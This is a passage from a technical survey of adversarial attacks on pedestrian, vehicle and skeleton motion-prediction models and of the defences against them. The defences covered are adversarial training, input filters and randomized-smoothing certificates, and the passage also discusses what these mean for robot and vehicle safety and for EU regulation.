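A shared way of treating neighbours is unlikely to explain why S-ATTack's perturbations transfer so well if even copies of the same design learn to use different neighbours. A shared reliance on the attacked person's latest position seems more plausible, though nobody has tested both on the same models.

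### Gaps in the data and missing rules

Weak learning doesn't fully explain why chosen perturbations do so much more damage than random ones. When Jost and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of QEANet and LAformer, the error typically changed by only 1% to 2%. Noise from real sensors may do more damage. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) tested DeMo++, one of the ten best models on the Argoverse 2 driving benchmark, with errors in position, speed and heading that depended on distance from the observing car. The model's forecasts got worse.

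Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest two reasons why their attack works, but leave both for later study. One is that small datasets leave many possible inputs unexplored. ETH and UCY together contain 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes, and the SBU collection has about 300 interactions. Recordings of near-collisions are rarer still, so training seldom penalises a model for mishandling them.

The other suggested reason is that the networks have no built-in rule against collisions. Social Forces has one, and the transferred attacks hardly affected it. Such a rule should matter most when data is scarce, because a network has to learn from examples any rule its designers don't build in.

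Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar scenes are a problem. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) trained four vehicle models on Waymo scenes with relatively few irrelevant road users, then tested them on the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, after deleting those users. The average displacement error was 23% to 35% higher than on familiar scenes. With an ordinary random split of the data, the error changed by about 1% or less.

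A simple model that received only the car's own past did just 6% worse on the unfamiliar scenes. This suggests that most of the drop in the other four models comes from the extra information they use. That information includes both the road map and the neighbours, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The simple model was also much less accurate overall, so it had less accuracy to lose.

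Roelofs and colleagues found that models trained on more data were more accurate and less sensitive to deletions. They also noticed that overfitted models were more sensitive. In some scenes, deleting other cars led to forecasts that broke the rules of the road, as if the model had been inferring the lanes from traffic instead of from the map.

More data is unlikely to make the models robust to adversarial perturbations, because image classifiers trained on far larger datasets are also vulnerable to them. Retraining on attacked examples helps more directly, because it adds some of the inputs that the training data lacked. The evidence suggests that the models are fooled partly because they learned interaction weakly and partly because they are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. The claim that models never learned to use information about other people holds at most for some pedestrian models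 on sparse recordings.

None of these experiments used a reaction model. Koren's networks never receive the reactor's own past, so they can't rely on it and have to use the other person, even if only crudely.

### Is there an intention to misread?

Koren and colleagues describe their attack as making a model misinterpret the actor's intention. However, the networks were trained only to place the reactor's joints correctly, on data that didn't record anyone's intentions.

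People can make the same movement with different intentions. In the SBU recordings, a person who extends an arm may want to shake hands or pass an object. A network that receives only joint positions can learn which reactions usually follow that movement, but it has no other information about the person's intention.

Some trajectory models have a component with "intention" in its name. Zou and colleagues list "self intention", the walker's choice of destination, as one of three influences on a path, but their model calculates it from the walker's recorded positions. Two people with identical recorded paths get the same "self intention", even if one is about to stop at a shop window. Changing the recorded positions changes the calculated "self intention", whether or not the walker's plans have changed.

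"Misreading an intention" can mean just that a model predicts a reaction suited to a different action. Koren's experiment supports this, within the limits of its loose thresholds. It can also mean, more strongly, that the network has an internal state that distinguishes a handshake from a punch, and that the attack switches this state. A network could have such a state even without labels. The original DeepGRU could classify the SBU interactions accurately, so a network of this kind can hold the necessary information.

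Researchers could test the stronger claim by training a simple classifier to identify the action from the network's internal state on unaltered recordings, then applying it to the altered handshake. If the classifier identified a punch, and changing the internal state directly also changed the predicted reaction, they could fairly say that the network had mistaken one action for another. If the classifier still identified a handshake while the output showed a punch, the attack would disrupt how the network produces a reaction, not how it identifies the action. Koren and colleagues examined only the output, so their results fit either explanation.

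## Which defences work, and what can be guaranteed?

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples. Developers attack the model during training, then adjust its weights so that it predicts the true future from the altered past. They look for the weights θ that solve

min_θ average over (X, Y) of [ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L( f_θ(X + δ), Y ) ]

Here X is a recorded past, Y is the future that followed it, δ is the perturbation and L is the prediction error. The inner maximum is the attack, usually a few rounds of PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Developers have to generate new perturbations as the weights change, because one that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one.

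### Training on attacked examples

Saadatnejad and colleagues retrained D-Pool on a mix of ordinary scenes and scenes altered by S-ATTack, their attack that makes models predict collisions. For comparison, they also retrained it with random noise. In these tests, the attack could move each recorded position by at most 3 centimetres.

| Version of D-Pool | ADE | Collision rate, no attack | Collision rate, 3 cm attack |
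|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 m | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Retrained with random noise | 0.57 m | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Retrained with attacked scenes | 0.60 m | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Retraining on attacked scenes removed more than half of the predicted collisions under attack, while retraining with random noise made almost no difference. The model retrained on attacked scenes also predicted slightly fewer collisions without an attack, although its forecasts were about 5% less accurate. But this defence was tested with perturbations of up to 3 centimetres, whereas the main experiments allowed 20 centimetres and the original model's collision rate reached 88.0%. The paper shows one scene in which the retrained model withstood a larger perturbation, but gives no collision rate for the full 20 centimetres.

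Adversarial training is harder for many vehicle models because they use random numbers to choose among several plausible futures. The gradient can change from one draw to the next, so PGD finds only weak perturbations, and training on these gives little protection. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) avoided this by fixing the random numbers at their most likely values during the attack. They also trained on unaltered scenes, added realistic variations of the recorded drives, and penalised large changes in the model's internal summary of the past.

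The table shows their results for AgentFormer on nuScenes, measured as the ADE of the best of five forecasts. The team trained a separate model for each attack size, so the retrained models have two error values without an attack, one for each attack size used in training.

| Training | No attack | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.52–2.56 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
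| Full method | 1.91–1.95 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

Standard adversarial training reduced the forecasting error under the 0.5-metre attack by a quarter, but raised the error without an attack by about 35%. The full method reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the error without an attack by only 3%.

Most of the protection seems to come from the stronger attack used in training. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, standard adversarial training left an error of 9.20 metres under the 1-metre attack. Fixing the random numbers reduced this to 4.35 metres, and all the other additions together reduced it only a little further, to 3.82. Those additions mainly restored accuracy on unaltered scenes, where the error fell from 2.55 to 2.11 metres. The team also connected the retrained AgentFormer to a simulated planner and attacked consecutive forecasts. The planner had no collisions, compared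 with ten using the original model.

Adversarial training may protect a model much less well against kinds of attack that the training did not include. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a vehicle model, LaneGCN, against one of three kinds of attack at a time, then tested it against all three. Each column below shows the error that the attack was designed to increase.

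| Trained against | Attack on the ADE | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.17 m | 1.58 m | 3.59 m |
| Attack on the ADE | 3.76 m | 0.83 m | 2.66 m |
| Sideways attack | 4.28 m | 0.59 m | 3.01 m |
| Forward attack | 3.33 m | 0.60 m | 1.64 m |

Training against forward attacks gave almost full protection against sideways attacks, and it protected against attacks on the ADE better than training on those attacks did. Training against sideways attacks reduced the error from forward attacks by only 16%. Developers therefore can't assume that the attack they are most worried about is the best one to train on.

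Jiao and colleagues' own method gives the model internal features for the time gap to the car in front and for the manoeuvre (going straight, left or right), and trains these features to stay correct under attack. After training against attacks on the ADE, the forward error was 1.45 metres instead of 2.66. However, the model became less accurate without an attack, and its ADE on the Argoverse 2 recordings rose from 0.79 to 1.20 metres.

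### Filters, and attackers who know about them

Filtering a model's input doesn't require retraining the model. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the recorded positions in each path and gave D-Pool the smoothed path. The collision rate under attack fell from 88.0% to 61.6%.

A polynomial of this kind has five coefficients, so it describes the nine *x* positions with five numbers and the nine *y* positions with another five. The attacker can still choose 18 numbers, but only 10 independent combinations of them affect the filter's output. The filter removes most of a zigzag from step to step but leaves a gradual drift to one side almost unchanged.

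An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a drift from the start. The team tested such an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence as well as the model, by smoothing the perturbation after every round, and the collision rate rose again to 72.0%. The filter therefore lowers the collision rate by at most 16 percentage points, from 88.0% to 72.0%, and a better search might reduce this benefit further.

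Filtering can also make forecasts worse when there is no attack. When Cao, Xu and colleagues tested a filter on AgentFormer for comparison, it lowered the error under the 0.5-metre attack from 5.09 to 4.43 metres but raised the unattacked error from 1.86 to 2.40 metres. Filtering only the paths that a detector had flagged as suspicious gave nearly the same protection and raised the unattacked error less, to 2.08 metres. An adaptive attacker would try to evade the detector as well as the filter.

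Testing a defence only with an ordinary attack such as PGD can also be misleading. The attack may fail because the model has become harder to fool, or because the defence has made the gradient useless without removing the weakness. AgentFormer's random numbers made the gradient useless until Cao, Xu and colleagues held them constant. An adaptive attack's failure is evidence of robustness only if the attack can work around such obstacles.

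### Defences for skeleton models

Most skeleton defences have been designed for models that classify actions. Nobody appears to have tested one on a model that predicts a partner's reaction.

The newest defence, *QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026), rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before the network processes it, and replaces some of the network's internal values with the nearest entries from a learned list. If an attacker raises a coordinate from 0.62 to 0.63, it still rounds to 0.6, so the change has no effect. But if the attacker raises it from 0.645 to 0.655, the rounded value changes from 0.6 to 0.7. Rounding therefore removes most shifts of 0.01 but enlarges a few tenfold.

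Rounding also disrupts PGD, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. An adaptive attacker can get around this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Chen and colleagues use the same method to train their own network. They report better resistance to both white-box and black-box attacks. The black-box result is more informative, because a black-box attack that uses no gradients can't fail because the gradient is zero.

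Other defences have done badly against attacks their designers did not anticipate. *BEAT* is a form of adversarial training that, according to *TASAR* (2024), models the probability of clean movements, attacked movements and the classifier together. Cao, Ye and colleagues tested it against ISAAC-K, their attack on skeleton data in transit. The attack still succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, about as often as without *BEAT*.

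They then trained a classifier against ISAAC-K itself, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 98% to 90%. They suspect the five rounds of PGD used in training were too few to produce strong examples. This fits the results for AgentFormer, where using a stronger attack in training made the largest difference.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In its simplest form, randomized smoothing averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. If f is the original model, the smoothed model is

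g(x) = average of f(x + noise)

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In practice, the average is over a limited number of random copies. Two similar inputs have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ very much. The original model may react sharply to a small change, but the smoothed model reacts more gradually.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, from a team at TU Delft, tested randomized smoothing in March 2026 on two vehicle models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. The recordings came from L-GAP (left turns in a driving simulator) and rounD (German roundabouts). The attack altered the car's controls, so the resulting paths were drivable. For the defence, the team made 20 copies of each input, added noise to either the car's positions or its controls, and averaged the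 forecasts.

The table shows the ADE in metres, with noise equivalent to about 0.25 metres.

| Model and recordings | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions, in use only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Controls, in training and use | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
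| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls, in use only | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions, in use only | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls, in use only | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

The most striking improvement is for Trajectron++ on rounD, where smoothing in both training and use cut the error under a 0.25-metre attack from 4.989 to 0.487 metres. It also more than tripled the error without an attack, from 0.116 to 0.376 metres. The Delft team acknowledges this exception when discussing the results, but in its conclusion it describes the loss of accuracy as "at most a marginal reduction".

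The other improvements were much smaller. On L-GAP, smoothing improved Trajectron++'s forecasts under attack by only a few per cent. The wrong kind of noise can also make a model's forecasts worse. When the team added four times as much noise to the controls of Trajectron++ on rounD without retraining the model, the error under the 0.25-metre attack rose to 10.6 metres, more than twice the error with no defence.

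The paper doesn't state whether the attacks targeted the smoothed model or only the original one, but its results suggest only the original. An attacker who may move a car by 1 metre can also use any perturbation within 0.5 metres, so a good attack should do at least as much damage with the larger limit. For the smoothed ADAPT on L-GAP, however, the error fell from 1.558 metres with the 0.5-metre limit to 1.428 metres with the 1-metre limit. With much stronger noise on its positions, ADAPT had a lower error under attack (5.716 metres) than without one (6.576 metres).

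Perturbations made for the unsmoothed model could easily produce this pattern, although a poor search or the small number of copies might also explain it. An adaptive attack would calculate the gradient for many noisy copies and follow the average. Until someone runs that test, these results probably overstate how well smoothing works against an attacker who knows about it.

### How smoothing leads to a guarantee

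Unlike filters and adversarial training, randomized smoothing can come with a proof that no attack below a certain size, called the certified radius, will succeed. The proof requires the right kind of output, and it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

In the derivation, a noisy copy is safe if the forecast made from it is good enough, and *p* is the probability that a random copy is safe. The attacker moves the original input by a total distance *r*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. For example, moving eight positions by 10 centimetres each gives √8 × 10, or about 28 centimetres. The noisy copies all move by the same amount as the input, so some that were safe may no longer be.

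In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the safe inputs from the unsafe ones, and the attacker moves straight towards it. No other arrangement with the same *p* loses more safe copies. Along the attacker's direction, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The distance from the original input to the boundary must therefore be σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal value is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. After the attack, the distance has shrunk by *r*, so the probability that a copy is safe is

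Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This stays at or above one half as long as *r* is no larger than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.4 metres and 97.7% of copies are safe, the boundary is two standard deviations away and R is 0.8 metres. The derivation doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the guarantee holds however the attacker finds the perturbation and whatever they know about the defence.

### What TrajRS proves

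TrajRS, the method that Zhang, Jin and colleagues published in June 2026, applies this formula to pedestrian forecasts. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies. Even if all 10,000 are safe, the true probability could be slightly below 1. The team therefore uses the lowest value of *p* that would still give 10,000 safe copies with a probability of 0.001:

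p^10,000 = 0.001, so p ≈ 0.99931 and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.2

The largest radius this procedure can certify is therefore about 3.2σ. With σ at 0.4 metres, that is 1.28 metres over the whole input. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over one walker's eight recorded positions, each can move by 1.28/√8, or about 45 centimetres, which is more than twice what S-ATTack allows. The limit rises only slowly with the number of copies sampled, since 1,000 already give about 2.5σ.

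The tests covered 500 samples from the ETH and UCY recordings and the Stanford Drone Dataset. At each radius up to the largest certified radius, the share of samples with a safe forecast and a guarantee was higher than the share on which the unsmoothed models withstood PGD. This is strong evidence that smoothing helps, because the smoothed models' figure is a proven minimum, while the unsmoothed models might do even worse under a stronger attack.

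The effect of smoothing on accuracy varied by model. With σ at 0.4 metres, the ADE of the best of 20 forecasts fell slightly for Trajectron++, from 0.29 to 0.27 metres, but rose for MemoNet, from 0.21 to 0.39. The improvements probably come from how TrajRS combines forecasts. It sorts them into clusters and returns a central forecast from each, which drops many of the more extreme ones. Clustering also avoids the problem that, when half the forecasts go left around an obstacle and half go right, a simple average goes straight into it.

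The certificate proves less than its size suggests:

- A noisy copy counts as safe if at least one of its 20 forecasts has an ADE of no more than 2 metres. The other 19 can be badly wrong, and 2 metres can be the difference between standing on the pavement and standing in the road.
- Checking this requires the pedestrian's true future. Researchers can do it with a recording, but a car can't do it while the pedestrian is still deciding where to go.
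- The guarantee is that at least half of the noisy runs will contain a safe forecast. It doesn't cover the particular path that TrajRS returns, and TrajRS also uses the true future to choose that path.
- The radius limits the combined change to everyone's recorded positions. The paper's definitions give each person a separate allowance, but its theorem does not. If an attacker alters ten people equally, 1.28 metres comes to only about 14 centimetres per position.

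Zhang, Jin and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which in practice requires about 99% of a copy's forecasts to be within the tolerance. In one scene outside a hotel, with σ at 0.3 metres and 1,000 copies, Trajectron++ and the diffusion model MID got a certified radius of 0.73 metres. AgentFormer and MemoNet got none until the team relaxed the tolerance to 3 metres. This version would be much more useful to a planner, which cannot identify the good forecast among 20. But the published results come from a few hand-picked scenes.

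Computation is another obstacle. With 10,000 copies and 20 forecasts for each, certifying a single scene takes 200,000 forecasts.

### A guarantee without the true future

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, from 2024, certifies how far the forecast itself can move. Bahari and colleagues take the median of the noisy outputs, separately for each predicted coordinate. If the attacker changes the input by a total distance of at most R, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

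from Φ(−R/σ) to Φ(R/σ)

With R at 0.1 metres and σ at 0.2 metres, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forecasts made from the noisy copies. Suppose that, at a given step, 31% of these forecasts place a pedestrian less than 4.6 metres along the street and 69% place them less than 5.3 metres along. No attack within the limit can then move the smoothed forecast outside the range of 4.6 to 5.3 metres. More noise moves both percentiles closer to the 50th, which usually narrows the bounds but makes the forecast less accurate.

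For a model that makes one forecast, this calculation doesn't use the true future, so a vehicle could do it on the road. For a model that makes several, the team certifies the forecast closest to the truth, which requires knowing the true future. With 100 copies, a standard graphics card produced each forecast in less than 0.1 seconds.

The team also passed each noisy copy through a Wiener filter, which removes some of the noise before the model makes its forecast. This made the bounds much tighter. For EqMotion, at the same accuracy, the distance from the final predicted position to the farthest point within the bounds shrank from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

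| Model | Final error before smoothing | Final error after smoothing | Worst final error within the bounds | Scenes with a neighbour inside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly here. The last column shows the share of scenes in which the proof can't rule out that the forecast will run into a neighbour's real path. The bounds describe the worst case, which a real attack may never reach, so an attacker couldn't necessarily cause a collision in half the scenes.

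The input limit of 0.1 metres is very small, equivalent to 3.3 centimetres per position when spread evenly over nine recorded positions. S-ATTack changed D-Pool's inputs by an average of 4.2 centimetres per position, or at least 12.6 centimetres in total by the same measure, so a typical successful attack falls just outside the guarantee. Covering everyone in the scene instead of one person also widened EqMotion's bounds at the final step from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

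| | Bahari and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (TrajRS) |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | How far the forecast can move | Whether most noisy runs contain a forecast close to the truth |
| True future needed | Not for single-forecast models | Yes |
| Largest total change | 0.1 m | About 1.28 m with σ = 0.4 m |
| Per position, for one walker | 3.3 cm | 45 cm |
| Noisy copies | 100 | 10,000 |
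| Correction for sampling error | None in the published code | 99.9% confidence |

The missing correction weakens Bahari and colleagues' claim to a guarantee. Their formula is exact for the true percentiles, but their code uses the percentiles of 100 random copies as if they were the true ones. With so few copies, an estimate of the 69th percentile can easily be off by four or five percentage points, so the real bounds may be somewhat wider than the published ones. Using more copies and adding a margin for error would fix this, but the method would be slower and the bounds wider.

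### Why body movements are harder to certify

These certificates limit the total distance the input moves, while the usual attack budget limits the change to each value separately. An attacker who shifts *n* values by ε each moves the input a total distance of ε × √*n*. This is only 4ε for a walker with 16 coordinates, but far more for a skeleton sequence with hundreds or thousands.

In Koren and colleagues' attack on reaction models, a two-second clip has 450 depths, and shifting each by 0.3 moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 6.4. If the largest radius is 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, covering this attack would require a σ of 2, a quarter of the full depth range. Noise that strong would scatter the actor's joints across a large part of the room, and a model could hardly distinguish a handshake from a kick.

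Cao, Ye and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a smoothing defence for action classifiers. The defence was based on earlier work by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who added noise to movements and filtered them over time. Only 0% to 7% of the altered movements were within the certified radius. The proof did not cover the rest, though the smoothed classifier may still have classified some of them correctly.

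Larger guarantees also have a drawback for any model of human behaviour, because they cover real changes in what a person does as well as changes an attacker makes to the data. If the forecast is guaranteed to hardly move for any 20-centimetre change, the model will also hardly respond when a pedestrian really does hesitate at the kerb.

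## What follows for robots and vehicles that act on these predictions?

A wrong forecast can hurt someone only if a machine acts on it, and the error can shrink or grow at every stage of the system. In a typical robot or self-driving car, sensors and tracking software locate the people nearby, and the prediction model forecasts what they will do. A planner then chooses the machine's next movement, safety limits may slow or stop that movement, and the motors carry out the resulting command.

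| Stage | What could stop the error | What could enlarge it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Tracking that combines many frames, so a brief error fades | Losing track of a person, or an attack that lasts for the whole encounter |
| Prediction | Several forecasts with probabilities, so the planner can allow for each | A shift of a few centimetres that grows over the length of the forecast |
| Planning | A fresh plan several times a second | Treating one forecast as certain and braking or swerving hard |
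| Safety limits | Caps on speed, force and distance that don't use the forecast | Limits that rely on the same altered sensor data |
| Motion | Light arms and soft surfaces | Momentum, sharp tools, or a robot that falls over when it loses power |

Developers could avoid the problem by ignoring forecasts altogether, but they would lose the safety benefits of prediction. In *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020) had a person make reaching movements near an industrial robot arm while ignoring what it did. They ran 80 trials with each of four prediction models and 80 in which the robot used only the person's current position. Prediction doubled the average distance between the person and the robot, which was the study's safety score.

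The forecasts were not very accurate. A neural network that kept adjusting to the person mispredicted the wrist's position by 12 centimetres on average, and a fixed one by 23 centimetres. Imperfect forecasts can evidently still make a robot safer, at least when nobody has caused the errors deliberately. The robot also had a short-term planner for safety and a longer-term one for efficiency, but both were in the module that received the forecasts, so the safety planner may not have been an independent check.

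### An offered hand mistaken for a threat

Suppose a hotel guest holds out a hand to a service robot, and the model outputs the reaction to a punch, raising an arm fast to block it. If the robot copied this movement, its hand might hit the guest at 2 metres per second.

The main guidance on robots that work beside people is ISO/TS 15066, from the International Organization for Standardization. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four ways of working that the guidance describes. The robot can stop whenever someone enters its workspace, move only while a person guides it by hand, slow down as people come closer, or touch people with limited force.

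A robot that relies on distance has to start stopping early enough. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

D = v_p · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b + m

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the robot's reaction time, t_s is its stopping time, b is its braking distance and m is a margin for measurement error. Suppose the guest approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second, with 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the guest covers 64 centimetres. The robot covers 10 centimetres before braking and about 15 while braking. With a margin of 10 centimetres, the robot has to start reacting when the guest is 99 centimetres away. The formula doesn't use the forecast, so predicting a punch doesn't change this distance.

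But a robot that always stops a metre away can't shake hands. For that it needs a limit on force. If the guest's body compresses like a spring of stiffness *k*, and all the energy of an arm of mass *m* goes into compressing it, the peak force is

F = v · √(k · m)

For a 3-kilogram arm and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 548 newtons at 2 metres per second and 68 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. To stay below 150 newtons, the arm must move no faster than about 0.55 metres per second. A controller can enforce that limit whatever the model outputs, so that if the arm hits the guest, the impact is less forceful. The controller must also cap the motors' force, because they can keep pushing if the guest is trapped against a wall.

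The distance limit depends on measuring the distance correctly. Koren and colleagues' attack could shift a joint's depth by about 38 centimetres, if the estimated conversion to metres is right. If the safety monitor used the same altered data, a guest 61 centimetres away would appear to be 99 centimetres away, and the robot would start stopping 28 centimetres too late even without the margin. Giving the monitor its own sensor would prevent this error. A force limit can work without a camera, because a robot can detect contact through its joints.

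Force limits are little help if the robot is holding a knife, because a blade can injure someone with very little force. Huang and colleagues therefore require robots to keep a minimum distance from people whenever they hold a dangerous tool.

Even an emergency stop can be dangerous, because a two-legged robot that loses power could fall on the guest. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power.

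### When the machine wrongly does nothing

Limits on a robot's speed and force do not help against an attack that makes it do less than it should, because a robot that stands still satisfies all of them. In two of Koren's three imagined encounters, the attacker wants the robot to do too little. Huang and colleagues argue that an attack that only makes a robot stall may not be a safety violation. That is reasonable for an arm slicing an apple, but not for a robot that should catch a falling patient.

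A car that takes no action usually continues at the same speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian 25 metres ahead starts to cross. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 18 metres. If an altered forecast wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and this delays braking by one second, the car travels another 14 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 35 kilometres per hour.

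An emergency brake that uses only the pedestrian's current position would reduce this danger. But it would react only once the pedestrian is in or nearly in the way, without the early warning that the forecast was supposed to provide.

A stricter rule would make the car slow down for anyone who could physically reach its path before it could stop. On a busy street, the car would then crawl past every pedestrian at the kerb. Developers use forecasts partly to let cars drive faster than this, and a rule that ignored forecasts completely would lose much of their benefit. But an attacker can exploit the car's reliance on forecasts by making a pedestrian seem likely to wait.

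### Tests on machines that act

Huang and colleagues tested how altered sensor data affects a physical robot, but they attacked action models rather than models that predict people. These action models, ACT and Baku, take camera images and output the robot's own next movements. A small network chose a direction to push the robot, such as towards a person, and PGD then altered the images until the model's output shifted that way.

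On recorded sequences from nine tasks, the attack caused a safety violation in an average of 50% of cases for ACT and 66% for Baku. The paper reports 52% for the tasks with the most dangerous tools, but its individual results for those tasks average 72%. In one scenario, altering about every third frame worked as well as altering all of them. The attack succeeded against ACT only 10% of the time when the team prepared it on a substitute model, compared with 50% when they had full access.

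In the physical test, the team trained ACT to make a robot arm cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and moved closer to them. The team altered recorded sequences and replayed them on the robot, so the attack didn't have to keep up with live images. They don't report a comparison without the attack or say whether any distance limit was active. With only ten trials, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The test shows that altered images can lead to a dangerous movement if no later stage prevents it, but not how often this would happen with ordinary safety limits.

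Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, tested a more cautious way for a robot to move through a crowd. They started with SARL, a navigation policy that learns by trial and error among simulated pedestrians. They then made the pedestrians less predictable:

movement = (1 − ρ) · normal avoidance + ρ · random movement

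The largest value of ρ rose from 0 to 0.5 during training. A separate network learned to estimate each pedestrian's ρ from their path, and the training penalised the robot for coming within ρ + 0.2 metres of them. The robot therefore learned to leave 0.2 metres around predictable pedestrians and up to 0.7 metres around the most erratic ones.

The team tested each version in 100 simulated scenarios, with up to 20 pedestrians who followed rules that were partly new to the robot.

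| Version | Scenarios with a collision | Total collisions | Time in someone's personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% |
| With random movement in training | 13% | 39 | 13.5% |
| Also with estimates of ρ | 20% | 84 | 13.1% |
| Also with adjustable distances | 11% | 28 | 10.8% |

Collisions across all 100 scenarios fell by 82%, from 153 to 28. For the hardest 10% and 5% of scenarios, the team instead reports time spent in people's personal space, which fell by 16 and 19 percentage points. The share of scenarios with any collision fell by a little over half.

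Random movement in training achieved most of this by itself, but retraining D-Pool with random noise gave almost no protection against S-ATTack. Random variation seems to prepare a model much better for unfamiliar people than for carefully chosen perturbations. None of the simulated pedestrians was trying to deceive the robot. An attacker might move in a way that produces a low estimate of ρ, which would bring the robot closer.

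The team also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot. It kept further away from people who stood still or stopped, something the simulated pedestrians in training never did. The robot's image processing was too slow and its camera's view too narrow for tests with people who zigzagged. Keeping a greater distance is less useful in a tight space.

Safety filters correct a robot's commands before they reach the motors. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the filters' guarantees for humanoid robots hold only when the settings suit the task and surroundings.

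Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacked reaction model controlled a robot.

### Accident or attack?

In Koren's exhibition story, the visitor triggers the punch by accident. To estimate how likely such accidents are, researchers would need to count failures across many ordinary encounters. If a robot completes *n* independent encounters without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A thousand flawless handshakes would put that limit at 0.3%. At that rate, a lobby robot that greets 200 people a day could still fail about four times a week.

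The encounters also have to involve many different people. Someone with a tremor, a walking stick or a wheelchair might trigger the same mistake every time, and a thousand handshakes with seven laboratory volunteers would probably not reveal it. Tracking errors also need to be realistic.

A low accident rate is weak evidence of safety against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for a rare movement that fools the model and then repeat it. To bound that risk, developers need either a certificate that covers changes of the relevant size or results from testing with strong attacks that take the defences into account. They also need to know what access an attacker could realistically get and whether a person could perform the movements that the search finds.

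The ANNIE experiments included attacks meant to push the robot in a random direction, which succeeded in 10% of cases. The team still optimised the images for the chosen direction, so this figure isn't an estimate of the accident rate.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act also separates accidents from attacks. *Article 15* (current text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. A separate paragraph requires resilience against deliberate manipulation, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

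Article 15 will apply to most robots only indirectly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July, moved machinery to a list of products that the article does not cover directly. Road vehicles were already on that list. For machinery, the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The same law clarifies when an AI system counts as a safety component, which is one of the conditions for many of the strictest rules. A system used only for convenience or better performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. A developer might argue that a handshake model isn't a safety component because separate force limits prevent injury. That argument would be harder to make for a car that relies on forecasts to decide when to brake.

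The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. Several of the European Union's requirements in it already bear on this problem:

- Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".
- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption.
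- Autonomous machines must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- Where relevant, such machines must respond to people appropriately, for example in words or through their own gestures and body movements.
- Mobile autonomous machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people nearby, or both.

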